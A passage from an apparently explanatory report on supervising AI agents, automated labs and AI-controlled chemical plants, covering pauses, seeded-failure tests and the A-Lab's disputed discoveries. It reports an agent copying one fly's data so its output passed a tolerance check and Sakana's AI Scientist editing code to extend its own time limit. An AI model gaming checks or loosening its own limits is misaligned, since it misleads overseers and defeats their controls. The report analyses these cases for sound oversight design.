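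Manual practice also consists mostly of routine work, so people need drills for the rare cases. Bainbridge says a crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. A still picture of the control panel can't teach them to recognise a fault from how readings change. Nobody can simulate unknown faults, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

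Drills should come as a surprise. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they had often practised, such as a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency was presented the way they had practised it, but less consistently and less appropriately when it came unexpectedly. A company that announces its drills and repeats the same one every quarter may mostly be testing whether people remember it.

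Drills are cheaper for coding agents than for aircraft, because a company can copy the software and data into an isolated environment. A trainer could have an agent corrupt a few hundred records there, then ask the supervisor to stop the agent, work out what changed and restore the data. Timing how long the supervisor takes to understand the problem, separately from how long they take to act, shows whether they need better information or more practice with the tools.

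### Handing over and pausing

A good handover summary can help people understand a failure faster. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine hospitals that introduced a standard handover format together with training. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the summaries came from people who could answer questions about them.

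An agent's account of the failure that led to a handover can be wrong, so the most important information in the handover should come from independent records. These should show which files and data changed, which commands are still running, which permissions the agent holds, and when the system last worked correctly. The agent can add its goal and assumptions, marked as its own account. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs to find where they differ.

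A safe pause gives the supervisor time to understand the failure. Suppose an agent sends one wrong invoice a minute. The supervisor notices after 5 minutes, then needs 30 minutes to find the cause and another 10 to correct it. If the agent keeps running, it sends 45 wrong invoices. If the supervisor pauses it on noticing the problem, and the pause takes a minute to work, the agent sends 6. The supervisor still needs 40 minutes to solve the problem, but the agent sends no more wrong invoices while it is paused.

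Taking over after a failure works only if people pause the agent before they are sure that something is wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff did not do this after the June alert. A company can make early pauses more likely by letting any supervisor order one without asking permission, and by making it easy to resume the work after a false alarm.

The pause also has to cover everything the agent started. Stopping the agent may leave scheduled jobs, other agents or half-finished transfers running, so a drill should check what is still active a few minutes later. Developers can design long tasks with frequent safe stopping points, for example by moving records in small batches and completing or undoing each batch as a unit.

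Some processes can't easily be stopped when something fails. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and shutting down a complex plant can be dangerous or very expensive. Bainbridge would leave the response to a person only if the process can wait several minutes while that person works out what is happening. If a failure develops somewhat faster, well-practised responses can give the person more time. If it takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. Where no such response can be built and failure would be unacceptable, she concludes that the process should not be built.

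## Supervising automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Instruments measure the results, a model interprets them, and the software uses the interpretation to choose the next experiment. The cycle can run overnight or for weeks.

An automated laboratory can have a physical accident, such as a fire or a spill, or produce a false finding, such as reporting that it made a material when it did not. An accident usually gives some outward sign, but people may have only seconds or minutes to detect it. A false finding often does no lasting harm until someone builds on it, so people may have days or weeks to find it, but nothing prompts them to look. Handling both therefore requires someone to respond to alarms immediately and an expert to check the results, which can often wait a few days.

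### The A-Lab's 17 days

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 17 days of continuous operation, the A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, for materials that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable.

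For each target material, models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground the product and placed it in an X-ray instrument. Other models used the X-ray measurement to estimate which compounds the product contained. If the target made up more than half of the product, the laboratory stopped working on that target. Otherwise the software proposed another recipe, using what earlier experiments had shown about the reactions.

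People chose the targets, loaded the powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with faults. The software chose the next recipe without waiting for them to confirm what a sample contained.

The original paper claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets, a 71% success rate. People made two more by intervening, for example by grinding and reheating a sample, for a total of 43.

### Known materials reported as new

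X-ray diffraction gives a pattern of peaks that depends on the arrangement of atoms in a crystal. The A-Lab's software adjusted a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern came close to the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A close match does not prove that the sample contains the expected crystal, because different crystals can have nearly identical patterns.

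In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined all 43 materials and concluded that none was new. They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 materials that the A-Lab paper had counted as full successes, and several errors in some of them.

| Error | Materials affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very badly | 18 |
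| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the material was already known | 3 |

In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share positions at random. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets contains only ordered structures. A known disordered material could therefore have an ordered version in the database that looked like a new material.

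One target was an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, which chemists had reported in disordered form in 1995. In the ordered version, one X-ray peak should be 59% as high as the tallest, compared with 33% in the disordered version. Leeman and colleagues found that the A-Lab's model greatly overestimated this peak, which is evidence against the ordered version. Five other targets were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment known since ancient Egypt. For some of these, X-rays can barely distinguish the ordered version from the disordered one, so even a perfect fit would not have shown which version the lab had made.

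Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated fitting was at "completely novice human level". In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab, had replied to Palgrave's first objections with more data, which he said confirmed that the laboratory had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

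A formal correction followed from Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*. By "new", Szymanski and colleagues explain, they had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They removed one material because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also analysed the X-ray patterns again by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the table.)

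The two sides now agree that the A-Lab paper did not establish 41 discoveries. They still disagree about how well the laboratory identified what it made, partly because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material. The re-analysis by Szymanski and colleagues has the advantage of using the original measurements, and reviewers checked it after publication. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and don't claim that their fits are definitive. But Szymanski and colleagues were checking their own work, and it took manual analysis to show which of the automated conclusions were sound.

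### When a check could have caught the errors

The novelty problem existed before the robots began any experiments. The A-Lab team screened its targets against several databases, but a search for an exact ordered structure won't find a disordered version of the same compound. A chemist who searched for each target's composition, ignoring the order of the atoms, could have found many of the known versions. The supplement to the corrected paper lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

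The laboratory could have caught doubtful identifications during the run. Each X-ray scan took eight minutes, and software could then have tried to explain the pattern with known compounds, including the starting powders, before accepting the target. Leeman and colleagues consider this check essential for any claim of a new material. The A-Lab's fitting software was rewarded in training for the narrower task of reducing the difference between the calculated and measured patterns, which doesn't reveal whether another compound would fit just as well. Szymanski and colleagues report training it on eight patterns from a single compound and testing it on three mixtures.

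If nobody checks an identification until publication, an error can also influence later experiments. A false success ends the search for that target. The A-Lab also recorded the reactions it observed and used them to skip recipes that seemed redundant, which could cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%. If it misidentified a product, it might skip a recipe that would have worked. Preventing this requires checking the identification before the software plans the next batch, although researchers can correct the published claim much later.

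When X-rays can't distinguish between two candidates, someone has to use another technique before the laboratory claims a discovery. Susan Latturner, a chemist who was not involved in the work, told Chemistry World that until AI systems can handle disorder, a knowledgeable person has to determine what the laboratory made. Even a knowledgeable reviewer may approve the same mistake if they check only whether the target fits the data.

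### One fly in place of the group

Software can also produce false findings from sound measurements. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The correct method is to calculate averages for each fly, then average across the flies.

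The agent produced a tidy file whose values fell within the allowed tolerance, so it would have passed. When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly as a stand-in for the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5. An agent that copies the third fly five times also gets 5, while one that copies the fifth gets 8. Checking the average therefore catches the copying only when the copied fly's speed-up differs from the average. The spread between flies would expose the copying in both cases, because the standard deviation would be 0 instead of about 2.2. The team could also double one fly's speeds and rerun the analysis. If the answer doesn't change, the agent isn't using that fly's data.

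These checks test something that must be true if the agent followed the method. They also work when nobody knows the right answer, as is usual in research. The tolerance check was possible only because the team had built the task with a known result.

Ryo, the lead researcher, used a check of this kind on another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. In a walking fly, one goes forward as the other goes back, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something is wrong with the data or the way the agent read it. A person can see this in seconds, before the agent calculates speeds and assigns labels.

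The check doesn't cover every error that can arise later. Ryo described one that can occur when data pass between the programming languages Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. An agent that overlooks the difference can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate and the graph looks plausible. If a step lasts ten frames and includes one change from ground to swing and one back, the shift mislabels two frames in ten. To catch this, the team could run the analysis on an artificial recording in which the leg lifts at exactly frame 100 and see whether the label changes there.

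Chemists can use similar checks. When the A-Lab repeatedly failed to make one target compound, Szymanski and colleagues measured the elements in a product and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms for each metal atom, instead of the 0.66 in the recipe. Some of the phosphate had evaporated in the furnace. Comparing the elements in the product with those in the ingredients can reveal such a loss even if nobody knows which compound formed.

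Someone who knows the field has to work out what must be true and which errors each check would miss. Specifying the method in the agent's instructions also helps, for example by requiring a table with one row per fly. The biology team hesitated to do this because an agent that receives the whole method has less to work out, which makes the test less informative. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run. A laboratory that wants a sound result rather than a measure of the agent's ability has little reason to leave the method unspecified. Passi and Singh studied a few cases closely and did not estimate how often agents make such errors.

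### Physical accidents

Automation can make laboratory work safer by keeping people away from dangerous substances. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) mentions equipment enclosures, as well as interlocks, which are devices that prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state, such as with its door open. But people still have to set up automated equipment and intervene often, which exposes them to the hazards again.

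Robots also detect less than a person in the room would. *PREVENT* (2025) points out that the distance and force sensors on mobile robots don't detect small hazards on the floor, such as a vial, a contaminated glove or a spill. A robot may drop a vial without detecting it. Spills and broken glass left unattended can lead to toxic exposure, fire or explosion, and the lithium batteries in mobile robots can explode in a fire.

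Szymanski and colleagues report that the A-Lab had an average fault rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half and 2,455 samples. Mechanical faults, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, made up 89% of the total. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples, or roughly twelve. After a fault, the affected task pauses until a person intervenes, while the other stations carry on. If nobody is on duty, an overnight fault can wait until morning. The fault rate measures interrupted work, not injuries or fires, and would not include a dropped vial that no sensor detected.

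Some proposals would stop dangerous instructions before a run. *Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out a framework of safety boundaries for self-driving laboratories. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) builds on it with a simulated copy of the laboratory. Software tests each plan in the simulation against limits on container volume, shaking speed, clearance between moving parts and which chemicals may mix, and plans that break a limit don't run. After a run, people can review a reconstruction that lines up the code with video and the contents of each container. However, the simulation can't detect the wrong powder in a correctly labelled bottle.

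Other researchers want AI models to watch for hazards. *Chemist Eye* (2025) proposes a safety monitor based on a model that interprets images and text. *Labference* (2026) describes LABSHIELD, a test that asks models about scenes shown from several viewpoints to assess whether they recognise hazards and plan safely. A good score would be encouraging, but a model that identifies a spill when asked about it may still overlook one while doing something else, as the models in Shin's radiology experiment overlooked dangerous findings outside their assigned task.

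The agent that runs the experiments should not be able to change its own limits. A furnace, for example, needs a temperature limit that no one can alter by editing code. Passi and Singh recall that when the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, experiments sometimes exceeded their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

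### A plan for a 72-hour run

Suppose a laboratory like the A-Lab runs from noon on Friday to noon on Monday with nobody in the room. One person is on call at home, and a chemist reviews results remotely each morning. At the A-Lab's pace of 21 recipes a day, the laboratory tests 63 recipes in nine furnace batches, each with seven experimental samples and one control. The plan and its limits are illustrative, and a real laboratory would need its own hazard assessment.

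The first step is to work out how quickly the person on call can respond. If it takes 5 minutes to wake up and read an alarm, 30 to travel, 10 to understand the problem and 5 to act, the response takes 50 minutes. Anything that could cause irreversible harm sooner needs a safeguard that works without that person.

| Hazard | Safeguard that needs no person | Task for the person on call |
|---|---|---|
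| Furnace overheats | A separate sensor cuts the power above a fixed temperature | Confirm that the furnace is cooling |
| Ventilation fails while samples give off gas | An airflow switch cuts the heating and the ethanol supply | Keep people out until the air is safe |
| Robot drops a hot crucible | A fireproof enclosure contains it, and a force limit stops the arm | Check the camera before restarting |
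| Software requests a dangerous mixture | The laboratory holds only powders that are safe in any combination it can make | None during the run |
| Control computer crashes | Heaters switch off unless they receive a signal every minute | Restart only after checking the samples |

Limiting the amount of material is also a safeguard. Some A-Lab recipes used ammonium phosphates, which release ammonia when heated. If each of eight samples contains 2 grams of ammonium dihydrogen phosphate, the batch can release at most about 2.4 grams of ammonia, or about 34 parts per million in a sealed room of 100 cubic metres. Halving the powder would halve this maximum, even if every sensor failed. The A-Lab team also removed some hazards in advance by excluding radioactive elements, mercury and arsenic from its targets.

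The team should also expect ordinary faults. At a rate of 3.9% per sample, 72 samples would produce about three faults. If the rate applies separately to each of the five kinds of task that the A-Lab recorded, the total would be about fourteen. Each station must therefore be able to wait safely, with no heater left on and no container of ethanol left open.

The plan has hold points at noon on Saturday and Sunday, when the laboratory may not start more work until the chemist approves it. A hold should come after the furnaces have cooled. With the A-Lab's heating programme, a batch heated to 900 °C takes about seven hours, including four at full temperature, and then several more to cool. Scanning the day's 24 samples takes a little over three hours, so with staggered batches the results can be ready by ten in the morning. If the chemist doesn't respond, the laboratory stays idle and loses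 only time.

At each hold, the chemist first checks the day's three controls, which are labeled like the experiments. One is a known compound that the software should identify. Another is a seeded failure, a known disordered compound that the software might mistake for a new ordered one. The third repeats an earlier sample. If the software gets any of them wrong, the chemist keeps the laboratory on hold until someone finds the reason.

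The chemist then reviews every claimed success and two randomly chosen claimed failures. About 30% of the A-Lab's recipes produced their target, so a day's 21 experiments should yield about six successes. With the two failures and the controls, the chemist has 11 patterns to review, which takes just under two hours at ten minutes each. For each success, the chemist needs to see the best fits with and without the target side by side. Reviewing only a random sample of the successes would be a poor substitute, since a small sample easily misses rare errors.

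On Monday, people repeat some of the work by hand. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target, so 63 recipes would cover about ten targets and produce perhaps six claimed materials. A chemist makes all six again from fresh powder. The chemist also repeats two of the failed targets, because a target recorded as a failure may have been a success. These eight samples fill one furnace batch. Someone who hasn't seen the software's answers should identify the products, preferably with a different instrument. If a sample made by hand doesn't match the laboratory's result, the team should withhold the related results until it knows whether the recipe, the robot or the analysis caused the difference.

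## Supervising industrial plants

A chemical plant runs day and night with tonnes of hot or flammable material inside, and even shutting it down carries risks. Its owners therefore add automatic safeguards rather than relying only on the control room operators. Safety engineers estimate how often each protection, including the operator, will fail. AI is now taking over some of the operators' work within this system.

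### Two valves for 35 days

Automatic controllers have adjusted most valves in modern plants for decades. The standard method, PID control, compares a measurement such as temperature with its target and adjusts a valve according to the size of the error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Advanced process control (APC) adds a model that predicts how the process will respond and sets the targets. Operators change targets, answer alarms, send colleagues to check equipment, and manage start-ups and shutdowns. They also step in when automatic control works poorly. For example, when rain suddenly cools a plant, experienced operators have to halt the automatic control and set values themselves, according to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems.

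From 17 January to 21 February 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR ran what they called the first autonomous control of a chemical plant by AI. The AI controlled two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had adjusted the valves by hand because neither proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control nor advanced process control (APC) could keep the liquid in the column at the right level while making the most of waste heat. They did this about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. At that rate, the AI replaced about 3,400 rounds of manual adjustment in 35 days.

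The AI learned by trial and error on a simulator of the column. Engineers then compared its choices with past operating data, including periods when something went wrong. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI began moving the valves itself only after those six months.

During the trial, Yokogawa's existing control system managed the production process, and its alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown stayed active. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do. Operators monitored the column and could stop the AI at any time. The companies had also planned what to do if it malfunctioned. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials, which acquired the business in April 2022, told a Yokogawa conference that nobody had to take over from the AI during the 35 days and that all the product met its specification.

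In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask if it was OK to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could stop it themselves but apparently felt they needed permission. The trial's goal may have added to the pressure not to intervene, since Chemical Processing reports that the column had to run for at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control before a scheduled shutdown.

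### Four years later

The AI still runs the column. Yokogawa (2023) claims that the AI cut the steam used to maintain the column's liquid level by 40% compared with manual control. This figure does not cover the whole plant. Sakura says that the AI has worked for more than four years without problems related to the model, and staff now put its reliability at "100%".

Four years are too short to support that figure. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4r), which is 5% when r is 0.75. Four years without a dangerous failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three failures in four years. Ruling out a rate above one in ten years would take 30 years without a failure. It is also unclear how much of the record belongs to one model. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay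 in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, while the customer story says that a revised version took over in April 2022. Both may be true, but the revised version would need its own checks.

Companies have since put AI in control of larger systems. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal, which strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, at the Fadhili plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. It claimed that the agents cut the use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, by 10–15% and greatly reduced manual intervention, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. In a frozen food business, an AI application chooses which combination of refrigeration machines to run and switches to it. Rockwell Automation (2026) says this has raised energy efficiency by 17%. These figures come from companies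 that sell the systems.

Yokogawa made AI functions a standard part of its main control system in November 2026, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). More plants can now use AI control without a special project, so fewer may spend close to the year and a half that Yokkaichi spent on preparation and testing.

Other companies leave the controls to people. Arkema, a chemical maker with 155 sites, uses AI only for recommendations "for now", its technical solutions director says in Alliancy's *Arkema, Lesaffre et Technip Energies misent sur la donnée*. Emerson (2026) sells agents that diagnose faults in power and water plants and suggest a response. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, a similar assistant from Honeywell warned operators an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial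 Operations Technology* (2026). Such warnings could double the time operators have to respond, provided few are false.

### What an operator's response is worth

Safety engineers put a number on human response in layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They start with one way an accident could happen and estimate how often the first thing goes wrong. Then they list the protections that could stop it from becoming an accident and give each a probability of failing when needed. If the protections are independent,

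accidents per year = upsets per year × probability that each protection fails, multiplied together

Suppose a column would overfill dangerously once a year without intervention. An alarm alerts the operator, who fails to prevent the accident one time in ten. An automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred.

| Situation | Operator fails | Shutdown fails | Accidents per year | On average, one in |
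|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Operator misses half the alarms | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Operator never responds | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| No automatic shutdown | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |

Accidents are five times as common as the design assumes if the operator misses half the alarms, and a hundred times as common if the shutdown system doesn't work.

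The value of 0.1 for an operator is a convention that applies only under certain conditions. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, limits any protection that runs through the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk, unless the control system itself meets the standard. Most alarms run through that system, so an alarm and the operator responding to it usually can't be given a value below 0.1. The 2001 guide to LOPA from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, cites published figures from 0.1 to 1 for a simple, well-documented action with ten minutes to respond. Its example uses 0.1, so the usual value is the most favourable in that range. With 40 minutes to respond, published figures went down to 0.01.

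To claim even 0.1, a company must show that someone is always there to respond, that the alarm is clear and unaffected by whatever caused the upset, that the operator has a written procedure and has practised it, and that there is enough time for the response to work. A general instruction to monitor the AI doesn't qualify, because it specifies neither a signal nor an action.

The 0.1 also covers the equipment that the operator depends on. If the sensor or alarm fails 2% of the time and the valve that the operator closes fails 3% of the time, the operator can fail only about 5% of the time before the total exceeds 0.1. Few of the people in the experiments on rare failures came close to a failure rate that low. Their miss rates can't simply replace the 0.1, because they were doing different tasks, mostly without a specific alarm and a practised response, but the results are a good reason to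 test the figure.

AI can change two numbers in the formula at once. Suppose it controls the column so well that upsets fall from one a year to one every five years, and the operators, who now seldom see an upset, miss half of the alarms instead of a tenth. Production is steadier, but the accident rate is still 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

The AI can also cause the upset. Under IEC 61511, analysts can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and they shouldn't assume better of an AI that works as part of that system. If such a failure starts the upset and the shutdown fails one time in a hundred, there are about 0.0009 accidents a year. Crediting the operator's response to the alarm would cut this to 0.00009, but only if the alarm still works when the AI fails. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy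 and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI in installations like Yokkaichi's can run on a separate computer linked to the control system. If the AI and the alarms run on the same controller, one fault could disable both, and the plant shouldn't claim credit for the operator.

### One sensor behind several protections

Multiplying the probabilities is invalid when protections share a part. In the example, suppose that the alarm and the shutdown use the same level sensor, which is stuck 0.5% of the time. The rest of the shutdown fails another 0.5% of the time, and the operator misses one in ten of the alarms that do sound. A stuck sensor defeats both protections, so the chance of an accident in each upset is

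0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0055

This is five and a half times the 0.001 in the table. Even a perfect operator would lower it only to 0.005.

The risk is greater if the AI uses the same sensor as the operator and the automatic shutdown. If the reading sticks slightly below target, the AI keeps adding liquid to raise it, so the same fault causes the overfilling and keeps the operator and the shutdown from detecting it. If the sensor sticks this way once in 50 years, the expected accident rate is also about once in 50 years.

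A similar failure happened without any AI at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, on 11 December 2005. The gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling, so the operators' screen showed a steady level and the alarms that depended on the gauge didn't sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people. More attentive operators might have asked why the level had stopped rising while petrol was still flowing in, but no alarm prompted them to check. Software can continuously compare the measured inflow with the change in level, which would have revealed the fault.

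### Safeguards that don't depend on attention

An independent safeguard needs its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the process. It has drawbacks, and some failures will not trigger it.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Failure it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shutdown system | Testing and needless shutdowns | A danger that its sensors don't measure |
| Pressure relief valve | Releases material that has to go somewhere safe | Anything that doesn't raise the pressure |
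| Hard limits on the AI's settings | Less room to save energy or react to a disturbance | A harmful combination of permitted settings |
| Automatic return to a safe state | Lost production, or more manual work | A fault that looks like normal operation |
| Limit on run length | Regular reviews and restarts | Harm that occurs before the limit |

A shutdown system is idle most of the time, so its failures can go unnoticed until it is tested or needed. If a valve sticks once in 50 years on average and technicians test it every T years, it stays stuck for half the test interval on average. The chance that it won't work when needed is therefore roughly 0.02 × T ÷ 2. Yearly tests give the 0.01 used in the example. Testing every four years to avoid interrupting production raises this to 0.04, which quadruples the number of accidents.

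A false alarm from a shutdown sensor stops the plant needlessly. If a plant has 100 such sensors and each gives a false alarm once in 20 years, the plant will stop needlessly five times a year. At an assumed $200,000 per shutdown, this costs $1 million a year. Restarting also takes the process through unusual conditions, in which accidents are more likely. Engineers therefore often install three sensors and shut the plant down only when at least two detect danger. If each sensor independently misses a real danger 1% of the time, at least two will miss it together only about 0.03% of the time, and two sensors will very rarely give false alarms on the same day. Faults with a common cause, such as a technician calibrating all three sensors wrongly, can make both kinds of failure more likely than these calculations predict.

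A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes its spring and needs no software or electricity. But it has to be large enough for the reaction, and the equipment that receives the released material has to be able to handle it. At Milford Haven, relief valves sent liquid into flare pipes that couldn't withstand it.

Hard limits on the AI take little effort to add but are easy to set badly. Suppose the AI may set the flow into a column and the flow out of it anywhere between 40 and 60 cubic metres an hour. At 60 in and 40 out, both flows are within their limits, but the last 10 cubic metres of free space will fill in half an hour. The difference between the flows needs a limit as well. A limit on how fast the AI can move a valve gives people more time, but it also slows the AI's response to a sudden rainstorm. Staff at Yokkaichi say they learn from valve movements that no human would think of,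 and tight limits would block some of these.

The control system can also take the AI offline automatically when its signal stops, its settings reach a limit or two sensors disagree. The plant then needs a safe way to run without it. PID control can take over where it worked well before. At Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the two valves by hand before the AI took over, so they would have to do that again. Staff there have said they can "simply stop the AI", but after four years some of them may have had little practice at adjusting the valves. ENEOS Materials also expects its experienced people to retire. Such a plant should find a fallback that needs neither the AI nor skilled operators, such as reducing the feed and letting the column circulate its own liquid until someone is ready.

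Practicing manual control would use little extra steam if the claimed savings are right. A 40% saving means that manual control uses 1.67 times as much steam. If each of four crews ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, manual operation would take up about 4.4% of the month and raise steam use by about 3%. The company would keep most of the saving and could measure whether its operators were still able to run the column manually.

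A limit on run length could serve the same purpose. The AI might have to return control after 30 days unless an engineer has compared its behaviour in that period with the previous month's and approved another run. The comparison can reveal slow drift in how the AI behaves.

Most of these safeguards miss a slow loss of quality. Suppose the instrument that measures product purity reads a little higher each week. The AI adjusts the column to keep the reading on target, so the screen shows the correct purity while the real purity falls by 0.05 percentage points a week. Pressures don't rise and no setting reaches a limit. After ten weeks the product is half a percentage point below specification. A weekly sample analysed on a different instrument would catch this without anyone watching the screen. The same sampling protects against an AI that lowers quality to save energy, which can happen if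 its reward measures quality poorly.

### Recoveries nobody had planned

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) covers only the accidents that engineers thought of. The main argument for keeping operators is that they can deal with accidents that nobody foresaw. The best-documented examples of this come from nuclear power, where plants have to report unusual events in detail.

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. Operators kept the reactor core covered with water by opening relief valves to lower the pressure, which let them use pumps from the normal system that were not intended for emergencies.

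The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded most of the cooling equipment at Fukushima Daini, a plant about 12 kilometres from the one that melted down. One external power line still worked. Over the next two days, about 200 workers carried and connected about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to power the surviving and replacement pumps. When pressure rose faster in one reactor than in another, the managers changed the order of the work. All four reactors had cooled to a safe temperature by 15 March. No automatic system could have done this, because the work included building a new power supply.

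People also make emergencies worse. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in June 1985, after the main water supply to the steam generators failed, an operator pressed the wrong pair of buttons and cut off the emergency supply. The emergency pumps then stopped. Other operators went to the pump rooms and restored the flow by hand after about 12 minutes, so the event counts as both a human error and a recovery. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

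A few famous cases can't establish a success rate, and operators probably also cause upsets that they then correct. But for supervising AI, it matters that the fire, flood or loss of water was obvious in each case, so nobody had to spot a rare failure among otherwise normal readings. The operators diagnosed the problem, improvised and did physical work. At Browns Ferry and Daini they had hours or days to do this, partly because automatic systems had already shut the reactors down or kept some equipment running.

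That supports keeping skilled people in plants that AI controls, with automatic protection against any problem that develops within minutes. It also affects how many people to keep. A company that lets AI handle routine adjustments may find that one operator can cover three units on an ordinary day. If it cuts staff to that level, it will have a third as many operators in an emergency that affects all three units, and they will know each unit less well.

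## Testing oversight, and what the law requires

If a company's supervisors have reported no failures for months, its AI system may be very reliable, or the supervisors may be missing things. Both produce the same quiet record. If failures occur independently and supervisors notice each one with probability H,

chance of a quiet record = e^(−expected failures × H)

Suppose one company's agents fail once every 2,000 hours on average, and its supervisors catch 10% of failures. Over 4,000 hours, the chance that the supervisors notice no failures is e^(−2 × 0.1), or about 82%. The chance is the same at a company whose agents fail once every 20,000 hours on average and whose supervisors catch every failure. But the first company has an average of 1.8 undetected failures over that period, and the second has none.

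Telling the two apart requires knowing how many failures there were to find. The company knows this for seeded failures, because it inserts them itself.

### How to run a test with seeded failures

Suppose ten people supervise agents that handle a company's invoices. A test manager from outside the group first chooses realistic types of failure, drawn from the agents' past mistakes and from incidents elsewhere. The list might include a discount applied to the wrong customers, a completion report that leaves out a skipped step, and an attempt to read the payroll file. Most should trigger no error or alert. To check that the fake failures are convincing, the manager can mix 20 of them with 20 real past failures and ask a colleague to sort the real from the fake. A colleague who sorts 30 of the 40 correctly is almost certainly doing better than guessing, so the fakes need more work.

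The manager then inserts the failures at random times throughout the shift. The supervisors should know that the company does this, but not when. Each fake failure has to appear where a real one would. In Anthropic's August study, for example, the dangerous command appeared in an ordinary permission prompt.

For each seeded failure, the manager records when its first sign appeared, when the supervisor noticed it and when the response would have taken effect. A detection should count only if it came within the detection window. If supervisors catch 18 of 30 failures in time, find 6 too late and never find the other 6, they noticed 80% but would have prevented harm in only 60%. An average delay for the 24 they noticed would leave out the 6 worst cases. The manager also has to count false alarms.

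A seeded failure must be harmless even if nobody finds it. The fake command can't run, and the wrong discount exists only in a copy of the records. The manager removes each fake at a set time, checks that no other work has used it, and tells the supervisor what it was. If the supervisor is about to take a costly step, such as halting all invoicing, the manager reveals the test first. If a real failure occurs, the manager cancels the test. In a chemical plant, this kind of test should be run in a simulator, because a false reading on a live display could cause an accident.

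The results should be broken down by type of failure and hour of the shift. These invented figures show why:

| Seeded failure | Caught in hours 1–4 | Caught in hours 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
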